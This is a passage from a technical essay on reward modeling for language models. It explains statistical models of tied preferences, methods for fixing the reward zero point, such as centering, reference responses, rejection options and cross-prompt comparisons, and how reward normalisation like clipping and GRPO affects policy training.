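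Dropping ties discards evidence about the size of a gap. A single forced choice carries no information about that size. Annotators who can declare a tie should do so less often as the gap grows, so even a single tie suggests a small gap. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses similar evidence. An AI judge names the qualities on which two cover letters differ, and when it doesn't mention a quality, the paper's model treats that as a sign that the letters are alike in it.

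Tie labels can also distinguish indifference from disagreement. A 60/40 vote may come from people who barely care or from two camps with strong opposite views. If they can choose a tie, people who barely care will do so often, while people with strong views hardly ever will.

### Two models of ties

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model by supposing that people can't detect very small differences. An annotator perceives the gap $g$ plus logistic noise, and declares a winner only if the result is further from zero than a threshold $\alpha$:

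$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(g-\alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-g-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g-\alpha) - \sigma(-g-\alpha).$$

This is symmetric ordinal regression with three labels instead of seven. At a threshold of zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Roger Davidson, a different Davidson from Marschak's co-author, proposed another extension in 1970. Write $\lambda = e^{r}$ for the strength of a response. Then

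$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\delta\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\delta\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}},$$

where $\delta$ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that two equally strong items tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$. A $\delta$ of 0.65 therefore gives equal responses the same 24% chance of a tie as a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5:

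| Gap | Rao-Kupper: win, loss, tie | Davidson: win, loss, tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38%, 38%, 24% | 38%, 38%, 24% |
| 2 | 82%, 8%, 11% | 73%, 10%, 17% |
| 4 | 97%, 1%, 2% | 90%, 2%, 8% |

Davidson's model keeps the rule that the odds of a win against a loss equal the ratio of the strengths, and adds the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, without assuming anything about perception. At a gap of 2, the odds of a win against a loss are $e^2$, or 7.4, the same as without ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model they are 10.8, because the threshold turns a larger share of losses than of wins into ties. Ties also become rare more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap grows.

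### What happens to the gaps without tie labels

Dropping ties therefore has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson's model, the remaining choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so dropping ties makes the estimates less precise without distorting them. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining choices exaggerate every gap in reward.

Forcing a choice has the opposite effect if annotators settle ties by tossing a coin. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that under the Rao-Kupper model a Bradley-Terry fit to such data gives the gap

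$$\hat g = g + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-g}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-g}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\alpha}.$$

The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. With $\theta$ at 5, which is a threshold of 1.6, the limit is 0.96. At that setting, unlimited judgements of each pair would give these gaps:

| True gap | Ties dropped | Ties settled by a coin |
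|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

Changing the unit can't correct either column, because it leaves the ratios between gaps the same. The largest true gap is 4 times the smallest, but the ratio is 3.4 with ties dropped and 5.3 with ties decided by coin toss. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response gives the same fit as the coin tosses, since half of them land each way.

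When forced to choose, an annotator whose perceived difference is below the threshold may follow a faint impression instead of flipping a coin. If so, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(g)$, and forced choices don't distort the gap.

### How a tie limits a gap

A win under the Rao-Kupper model has the loss $-\log\sigma(g-\alpha)$, which is the margin loss with $\alpha$ as the margin, so a larger gap always lowers it. The loss for a tie is lowest at a gap of zero and rises in both directions. For a pair with a current gap of 1 and a threshold $\alpha$ of 0.5, a tie pushes the gap down with a gradient of magnitude 0.44. The magnitude is 0.23 with a soft label of 0.5 and 0.18 under Davidson's model with the $\delta$ above. A forced choice that happened to favour the higher-scoring response would push the gap up with a gradient of magnitude 0.27.

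A single tie can be enough to make the estimated reward gap finite. If nine annotators all choose response A over B, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum. If a tenth calls the pair a tie, the Rao-Kupper loss is lowest at a gap of 2.7 with a threshold of 0.5, or 3.8 with a threshold of 1.6. The tie adds information, but the size of the gap also depends on the threshold, which is only a convention if the developer sets it by hand. Estimating the threshold from how often annotators declare ties would give it a better basis.

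### What a tie leaves open

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both depend on rewards only through the gap $g$. In Davidson's model, dividing every term by $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$ leaves only $e^{g/2}$, $e^{-g/2}$ and $\delta$. Adding 50 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no tie probability, so tie labels don't determine the prompt's offset either. A tie between two excellent answers to a tax question produces the same label and, for the same gap, the same loss as a tie between two useless ones.

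Values are also still measured in units of the noise scale. If an annotator needs a difference in value of $a$ to declare a winner and the noise scale is $s$, the threshold in the formula is $a/s$.

Ties could in principle help correct for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose the standard $a$ is 1 everywhere, while the noise scale is 1 for a tax question and 4 for a poem. Two equally good tax answers would tie 46% of the time and two equally good poems 12% of the time, so we could infer that the noise is four times as large for the poem. This only works if people apply the same standard to taxes and poetry. The usual practice of using one $\alpha$ for all prompts can't make this correction, because it assumes that the standard rises and falls with the noise.

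Tie labels are also ambiguous, because an annotator may find both responses good, find both bad, or be unable to tell which is better. In the earlier example of two contract summaries that differed in a liability clause, the true gap was 10, but few annotators checked the clause. Many would call the pair a tie, and training would then push the learned gap towards zero.

Some interfaces separate these cases. Christiano and colleagues had a separate option for pairs that couldn't be compared, and Chatbot Arena has one button for a tie and another for two bad answers, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Even so, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of a question predict draws between models better than the closeness of their ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues,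 2024) found that using one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots fitted the ties with errors above 10%.

### The experiments of 2024

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO, using ties they constructed themselves. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, which they scored with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, they took the pair of summaries with the smallest implicit reward gap for each Reddit post and treated it as tied. They set $\alpha$ and $\delta$ so that equal responses would tie half the time.

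Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response labelled as the winner, made the results worse on both tasks. Adding them with either tie model left quality about the same as training on clear pairs alone and kept the policy closer to the reference model.

The implicit reward gaps on new translation pairs show a clearer benefit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they were:

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps, tied pairs | Ratio of the second to the first |
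|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary DPO, ties forced | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Davidson | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

After training on clear pairs only, the policy strongly favoured one translation even when the two were nearly equal. Adding the tied pairs with one translation labelled the winner shrank the gaps between preferred and rejected translations for all pairs, so tied pairs were no easier to distinguish from clear ones. Only preference models that allow ties made the gaps for tied pairs small relative to those for clear pairs. However, these ties came from a metric that measures closeness directly, and ties labelled by people are noisier.

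Liu, Ge and Zhu looked for ties in an Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 human choices. They had no human tie labels, a limitation they acknowledge, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different shares of ties. As the share rose, their tie-aware version of DPO won more often against ordinary DPO, and it did clearly better when every pair was a tie.

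That last result is weaker evidence for the value of ties than it seems. At the start of a standard DPO run, every implicit reward gap is zero, which is where the tie loss is lowest, so training on ties alone should leave the policy unchanged. The comparison suggests that the starting policy beat one trained on forced choices between near-equal responses, which is a reason not to force such choices.

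Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, reject the Rao-Kupper model as needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people declare ties. They give a tie a soft label of 0.5 and "slightly better" a label between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.8. They assume only that the labels for a pair average to the share of people who prefer the first response.

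Suppose annotators who must choose would pick the first response 80% of the time. Their labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.16. If they can also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and they say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, the average label is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06. The best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, in both cases, and the labels with ties estimate it with less noise. This assumes that a response's wins plus half its ties equal the share of forced choices it would win. The assumption fails if annotators call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, as in Rao and Kupper's model, but follow faint impressions when forced to choose. With a reward gap of 2 and a threshold of 1.6, the first response would win 88% of forced choices, but its wins plus half its ties come to 79%.

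They simulated the labels with a large reward model, so the assumption held by construction, and trained two small models on them five times each. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with plain choices to 80.2% with ties and 81.0% with five degrees for a Llama model, and from 82.4% to 85.8% and 85.8% for a Gemma model. In a second experiment they kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

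| Share of ties | Held-out loss, Llama | RewardBench, Llama | Held-out loss, Gemma | RewardBench, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties barely changed the ranking but greatly reduced the loss, as one would expect if ties keep reward gaps from growing too large. If every pair is a tie, the best a model can do is give all responses the same reward, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

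### Human ties and later work

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, trained Mistral-7B with a Rao-Kupper version of DPO and a threshold of 0.5. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, making 17% of the training pairs ties raised this version's accuracy on held-out pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while ordinary DPO fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, making 20% of the pairs ties lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4% for the Rao-Kupper version and from 76.4% to 75.0% for ordinary DPO. The UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1 percentage point and some of these differences may be due to chance.

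Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of human ties in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They had professional annotators compare 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with a tie allowed on each criterion. They then trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss. On new pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gave many ties sizeable gaps in reward, while the Rao-Kupper model gave ties gaps near zero and kept large gaps for decisive pairs. The team set $\theta$ to 5 by hand, which implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video, uses the same value.

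Training on ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026), which learns simulations of simple environments from preferences, compared dropping ties with giving them a soft label of 0.5. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties lowered a baseline method's prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. These ties were exact, because a program labeled a pair as a tie only when the two predictions had equal errors.

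*SoliReward* (2025) starts from a yes-or-no label for each video and pairs the videos, sometimes across prompts. It treats two good videos as a tie, and the loss penalises any difference between their rewards. It does not treat two bad videos as a tie, on the grounds that this would make the reward model less able to discriminate. A tie across prompts does constrain the offsets, because it pulls together the scores of responses to two prompts. This information comes from the labels on single videos, which record whether each one is good and not merely whether it matches another.

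## Setting the zero point

Ties, graded labels and stated prices all describe the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so none of them determines the prompt's offset. Developers can choose a zero by convention, which gives every score a definite value but adds no information, or they can collect labels that give the zero a meaning.

| Method | What a score of zero means | New information about levels? |
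|---|---|---|
| Centering penalty | Midway between the two responses in a training pair | No |
| Subtracting a reference response's score | As good as the reference | Only if the reference's quality is known |
| Option to reject every response | People choose the response as often as they reject everything | Yes |
| Labels on single responses | Depends on the wording of the label | Yes |
| Comparisons across prompts | Nothing, but all linked prompts share the same zero | Yes |

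### Centering the rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues add the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair to the loss, multiplied by a small constant $\eta$:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2.$$

(Their printed formula adds the term to a quantity that training maximises, which would drive the rewards away from zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, has the correct sign.)

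The first term depends only on the difference between the rewards and the second only on their sum. If a pair has scores of 2.3 and 1.3 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.13 to the loss and pushes both scores down equally. The penalty is zero when they reach 0.5 and −0.5, with the gap still at 1. It would also be zero for scores of 50 and −50, so unlike a ridge penalty it does not set the unit. The term keeps only the sum of the scores close to zero, although the documentation of Swift, another training library, describes it as keeping the model's outputs close to zero.

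Eisenstein and colleagues needed the penalty because they combined five reward models into one, for example by taking the median of their scores. Offsets can then decide which response ranks first. In the earlier example, a developer took the lower of two models' scores, where one model scored the two responses 10 and 9 and the other scored them 0 and 3. Centering changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 in the first model and −1.5 and 1.5 in the second, so the second response ranks first whatever the offsets were. Averaging the models' scores wouldn't need centering to rank the responses, since an offset shifts both responses' averages equally.

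A convention is enough for this purpose. The models have to share a zero, but it doesn't matter what the zero means.

The penalty is now a standard option in training libraries. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to the same library, lists it as off by default and recommends a coefficient of 0.01. EasyDeL's *reward config* has a similar setting. The Hugging Face guide also mentions the older practice of subtracting a model's average score from every score. That removes a single constant shared by all prompts, so with 10,000 prompts, the 9,999 differences between their offsets remain.

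The penalty also determines those differences, but without measuring how good the responses are. Suppose one prompt has two poor responses, with true values of 1 and 0, and another has two fine ones, with true values of 9 and 8. Both pairs have a gap of 1, so after centering both have scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The poor response worth 1 then scores higher than the fine response worth 8. A developer who kept only the responses with scores above zero would keep the first and discard the second.

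A centered score also depends on which response it was paired with. A response worth 5 scores 0.5 if its partner is worth 4, and 2 if its partner is worth 1. A network that learns from many pairs will tend to put zero at the typical quality of the dataset's responses to that kind of prompt. If a stronger language model had written those responses, the same answer would score lower.

### Subtracting the score of a reference response

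Another way to remove the offset is to choose a reference response $y_0$ for each prompt and subtract its score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0).$$

Any offset cancels, so the result is the log odds that people prefer $y$ to the reference. This zero is easier to explain than the midpoint of a pair, but it shifts with the quality of the reference. If the references in the example are worth 0.5 and 8.5, the poor and the fine responses again get identical scores.

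The levels would be comparable if the references were equally good on every prompt. An empty response doesn't meet this condition, even though it is the same text everywhere, because it is a bad answer to a tax question and quite a good one to a request for help with poisoning someone. The reward model would also have to score a kind of text that annotators had rarely, if ever, compared with anything.

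An error in the reference's score shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, which is a reason to average over several references. In the test of selection across prompts mentioned earlier, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used twelve references per prompt, written by two small language models. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, whose annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 across six open reward models, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the references' average score before selecting lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33, depending on the model.

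The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The responses it added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while those it removed had averages of 3.15 to 3.31. Selections moved away from the prompts with the best candidates, as one would expect if the subtraction removed real differences in quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the references' average, using separate prompts to choose the best fraction. The best fraction was zero for five of the models, and for the sixth in one of two tests.

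In this dataset, 26% of the variation in ratings was between prompts, so subtracting each prompt's offset could remove real information about levels. If a reward model's offsets were pure noise, subtracting them would help. A developer can't tell which case applies from comparisons within prompts, and needs at least some ratings to check.

### An option to reject every response

Rho and Lee let annotators pick an outside option instead of a response, to indicate that none of the responses is acceptable. The idea comes from economic models of shoppers, who can always leave without buying anything.

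Let $u_i$ be the value of response $i$ and $t(x)$ the value of rejecting everything, which represents the annotator's standard for that prompt. If Gumbel noise affects each option and the annotator picks the highest total, the probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{t(x)} + \sum_j e^{u_j}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad r_i = u_i - t(x).$$

The second form results from dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{t(x)}$. The probability of rejecting everything is 1 over the same denominator. Dividing $P(i)$ by it leaves $e^{r_i}$, so

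$$r_i = \log\frac{P(i)}{P(\text{reject})}.$$

The reward is now the log odds of choosing the response against rejecting everything. Adding a constant to every response's reward no longer leaves the predictions unchanged:

| Rewards | First response chosen | Second chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

In every row, people choose the first response 2.7 times as often as the second. Ordinary comparisons would record only that ratio, so we need the rejections to tell the rows apart.

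Training uses the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. In the middle row, if the annotator picks the first response, a training step raises its score by 0.42 and lowers the second score by 0.21, in units of the learning rate. If the annotator rejects both, the step lowers the scores by 0.58 and 0.21, respectively. The labels affect the level of the scores because these changes don't cancel. In the Bradley-Terry loss they always cancel, so no label directly raises or lowers a pair's average score.

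A score far from zero is as hard to measure as a large gap between two scores. If annotators accept a response every time, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the labels show that the response is acceptable but not how good it is.

### What the zero of rejection means

Rho and Lee expect the standard $t(x)$ to vary with the prompt, since people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a piece of creative writing. They don't estimate it separately, so the reward model learns only how far each response is above or below it. The four responses from the earlier example show what difference this makes:

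| True values | Standard | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 5 | −4 and −5 |
| 9 and 8 | 5 | 4 and 3 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 9 and 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

If annotators apply the same standard to both prompts and the noise scale is also the same, the learned levels are comparable. If the standards are 0.5 and 8.5, the scores are the same as after centering, but they now show that annotators would accept one response to each prompt and reject the other. A chatbot needs this information to decide whether to answer a question or pass it to a human. But the scores would still mislead a developer selecting the best responses from a pool of limericks and medical answers.

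The standard also depends on the annotators. If strict annotators judge the medical prompts and lenient ones judge the poems, the scores partly reflect that difference in strictness.

The formula assumes that adding a response to the screen takes votes from all the other options in proportion to their shares. Rho and Lee call this a tolerable approximation but acknowledge that it does not suit closely related responses. Suppose half of all annotators find a response acceptable when it is shown alone, so its reward is 0. If it is then shown beside a near copy, anyone who rejects the first will presumably reject the copy too, so half still reject both and the other half split evenly between the two. The log odds of choosing the original over rejecting both are now $\ln(0.25/0.5)$, or −0.69, so the response appears unacceptable even though it has not changed. Language models often write similar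 responses to the same prompt, so this could be a common problem.

Rejections must also keep their natural frequency in the training data, even when they are very common. If a developer kept only a quarter of them, the log odds of choosing a response over rejecting it would rise by $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for every response. A response that annotators reject three times as often as they choose it would then score 0.29 instead of −1.10 and pass as acceptable. Rho and Lee suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs improvement.

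Some projects have already collected such labels but not used them. Rho and Lee note that annotators for one version of HelpSteer2 could mark a pair as having no valid response, and that the dataset's developers removed those pairs before training.

### Stopping at an acceptable response

Rho and Lee use the new zero in a sampling method they call best of mini-N in-loop. It divides a budget of, say, 32 responses into two batches of 16. It stops after the first batch if the highest score is above a threshold. Otherwise it generates the second batch and checks the best of all 32. If that response also fails, the system can return it anyway or decline to answer.

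The threshold can stay at zero if speed matters most. But scores contain errors, and the more responses a system samples, the more likely it is that some bad response will score above zero by mistake. For a more reliable setting, Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold $\tau_N$ with the number of responses $N$, so that

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0),$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score no higher than $v$. The best of $N$ responses to a hard prompt then passes the threshold as rarely as a single response would pass zero. If 97% of single responses score below zero, the threshold for a batch of 16 is the 99.8th percentile of the scores. To find hard prompts, they generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept those for which a statistical test indicated that fewer than 5% of responses were acceptable.

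In their experiment, the number of unacceptable responses that ordinary best-of-N sampling accepted rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with 32. They then compared this with the two versions of their method, using two batches of 16:

| Outcome | Ordinary best-of-32 | Raised thresholds | Threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable response accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable response accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
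| Unacceptable response rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable response rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |

(Each column adds up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts.)

Raising the thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, but partly because far fewer responses were accepted. The share of accepted responses that were unacceptable fell by roughly half, from 12% to 5.6%. The stricter version rejected 884 responses, of which 548 (62%) were acceptable. If a chatbot passed a question to a human whenever its response was rejected, 62% of those referrals would be unnecessary. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer would do.

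With the threshold at zero, the average time fell by just over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, and the number of false acceptances rose slightly.

All three columns use a reward model trained with the rejection option, and the ordinary method also counts a response as accepted when its score is above zero. The 70% reduction therefore measures the effect of raising the threshold. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on plain choices, so it doesn't show how much the rejection labels contributed.

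The setting was also narrow. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier replaced the annotators. The classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1 by how positive it was. Rejection always had a score of 0, so the standard was the same for every prompt. The experiment shows that a model can learn a fixed standard from noisy simulated choices, but it couldn't test what happens when people's standards differ.

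### Labels on single responses

If annotators see only one response and can accept or reject it, they give a yes-or-no label. The probability of acceptance is $\sigma(r)$, so the label directly constrains the level of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually accurate, have no free offset and need no centering before a developer combines them.

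Two yes-or-no labels can also reveal the noise scale. In their work on variance-aware reward models, Fang and colleagues ask of each response whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Their model gives each response an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, with normally distributed noise. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers of standard deviations on a normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgements above each threshold. Then

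$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

The low threshold is 0 and the high threshold is 1, a convention that sets the zero and the unit for all prompts. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so both the reward and the spread are 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the reward is still 1 but the spread is 2. The labels determine each response's reward and spread on this common scale, as long as "good" and "bad" mean the same on every prompt.

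Fang and colleagues had no human labels of this kind, so they took scores from an existing reward model or an AI judge and set cutoffs at two percentiles. The new model's levels therefore come from the model that produced the scores. If that model learned only from comparisons within prompts, its offsets are arbitrary, and the new model will copy them.

A model trained on MultiPref with labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, while a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7%. On PPE-P, it scored 58.2% and the plain model 59.3%. Both benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't test the reward levels, and the gain on RewardBench may come only from information about quality in the judge's labels.

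Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more direct test with human ratings. They split the squared error between rewards and ratings into two parts. The first measures how well the model reproduces the rating differences between a prompt's responses. The second is the squared difference between the responses' average reward and their average rating. Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 1 and 0. The average squared error is 6.5, of which the first part contributes 0.25 and the second 6.25.

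In the training experiment mentioned earlier, the models without averages used only the first part. The models with shuffled averages used both, so every prompt had a definite level but usually the wrong one. On 1,123 new HelpSteer prompts, the models trained with correct averages compared with the others as follows:

| | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average rating over models without averages | 0.095 | 0.118 |
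| Gain over models with shuffled averages | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, with correct averages | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, without averages | 74.2% | 76.1% |

Shuffled averages gave no consistent advantage over using no averages, so the benefit came from the information in the ratings, not from having a definite level. The gains are modest but not trivial. In the earlier test with larger reward models, selecting by score beat a random choice by about 0.4 to 0.5.

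People use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid and that single-response labels bring back. In the experiment on aesthetic judgements, two annotators' average marks differed by 1.35 points. If each rated all the responses to a different prompt, one prompt's responses would look that much better only because of who rated them. Having several annotators rate each prompt's responses would reduce the problem, as would assigning prompts to annotators at random and correcting for each annotator's average. Developers can also use comparisons to learn the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and use ratings only to set each prompt's overall level. Fang and colleagues found that their method lost little accuracy with only half of the single-response labels.

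### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could also link the prompts' offsets by comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another. Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons, though their reason is that annotators should make fewer mistakes on them.

Sun and colleagues argue that responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and that close comparisons are the hardest to get right. Suppose the values of responses to a prompt have a variance of 1, and the average values of different prompts also have a variance of 1. With a noise scale of 1, annotators would label 67.5% of pairs correctly when both responses share a prompt and 72.5% when the prompts differ. If the prompts' averages had a variance of 9, the second figure would be 84.3%. Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts never lowers the expected share of correct labels, under fairly general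 assumptions about how values are distributed and how accuracy rises with the difference in value between two responses.

The extra accuracy comes from differences between prompts, though. A label that ranks a good tax answer above a bad limerick may be little help in deciding which of two tax answers is better, and most uses of a reward model depend on that second kind of comparison.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model as the annotator to label 40,000 pairs, with mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula implies. In one condition both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, and in the other they came from random prompts. They then used each trained reward model to choose the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Comparisons across prompts gave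 better results than the same number of comparisons within prompts.

Two further conditions help to explain why. In both, ten responses to each prompt were scored. One condition paired the two middle responses, and the other paired the best with the worst. With the middle pairs, training within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and mixing prompts helped a lot. With the best and worst responses, mixing made little difference. The average score gap in randomly chosen pairs was close to that in the middle pairs, so the usual way of collecting data may waste many labels on near-ties.

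The results don't show that the learned levels were comparable across prompts, because best-of-N sampling only uses the order of responses to one prompt. The comparisons were also easier for the simulated annotator than they would be for a person, because it already had a number for every response and could compare a limerick with an answer to a tax question by subtracting one from the other.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to label, discusses when people could compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons make sense if people judge responses to all prompts by a single reward function. Changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which responses are good, so responses to the two versions are easy to compare. When prompts have less in common, the reward function might change too abruptly between them for one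 to be informative about the other.

When annotators compare responses to very different prompts, their answer depends on how they interpret the question. Suppose one response correctly names the capital of France, and another explains a medical test result well but leaves out a useful detail. The first wins if the question is which response comes closer to the best possible answer, but the second probably wins if the question is which did more for the person who asked. Each question defines a different common scale, so developers have to choose one and explain it to the annotators. They would probably want the first to select well-written training examples, but would need something closer to the second to decide which improvements matter most to users.

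Even perfect comparisons across prompts leave one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. They could show that every tax answer is better than every limerick without showing whether any tax answer is acceptable. Determining that constant would require a few rejections or single-response labels, judged by the same standard.

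## Normalising rewards before training a policy

Reinforcement learning software usually shifts or rescales a reward model's scores before using them to update the policy, so that the updates are neither too large nor too small. These steps use only the scores, so they can't add information about how good the responses are. They can remove it, including information that a developer paid annotators to supply.

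In Whitfill and Slocum's earlier example, correcting a medical recommendation was worth 100 and improving a text's style was worth 0.2. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly these gaps, and the policy writes two responses to each prompt. They score 0 and 100 on the medical prompt, and 0 and 0.2 on the style prompt. The common steps change the scores like this:

| Step | Medical prompt | Style prompt | Ratio of the two gaps |
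|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 100 | 0 and 0.2 | 500 |
| Standardise over both prompts | −0.58 and 1.73 | −0.58 and −0.57 | 500 |
| Clip at 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0.2 | 50 |
| Subtract each prompt's mean | −50 and 50 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 500 |
| Also divide by each prompt's standard deviation | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| Replace scores by evenly spaced ranks | −2 and 2 | −2 and 2 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid, with a reference score of 0 | −0.69 and 0.00 | −0.69 and −0.60 | 7.3 |

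### One factor for every prompt

Global standardisation subtracts the mean of all the scores in a dataset or batch and divides by their standard deviation, here 43.3. It shifts and scales the scores for every prompt by the same amounts, so the medical gap remains 500 times as large as the style gap. It only weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, as if the developer had multiplied $\beta$ by 43.3.

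Some systems divide rewards by a running average of their standard deviation, so the scaling factor changes during training. If that average falls from 2 to 1 as the policy's scores become more alike, each original unit of reward counts twice as much relative to the KL penalty, even though $\beta$ is unchanged.

The global standard deviation also includes differences between the prompts' offsets. Adding 1,000 to both style scores doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it raises the standard deviation from 43 to 476 and shrinks the medical gap from 2.31 to 0.21. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation removes these offsets.

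Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself, so that one extreme score can't dominate an update. It shrinks the largest gaps between scores, whether or not they are mistaken. It is also sensitive to offsets. With limits of −10 and 10, medical scores of 50 and 150 would both become 10, and the policy would get no extra reward for correcting the error. Subtracting the prompt's mean score before clipping is safer.

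### Subtracting the mean of a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, see little to dispute in this subtraction. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, just as an offset leaves the best policy unchanged, but it reduces noise. Without it, if two responses scored 1,000 and 1,000.2, each update would strongly reinforce whichever one the policy happened to sample.

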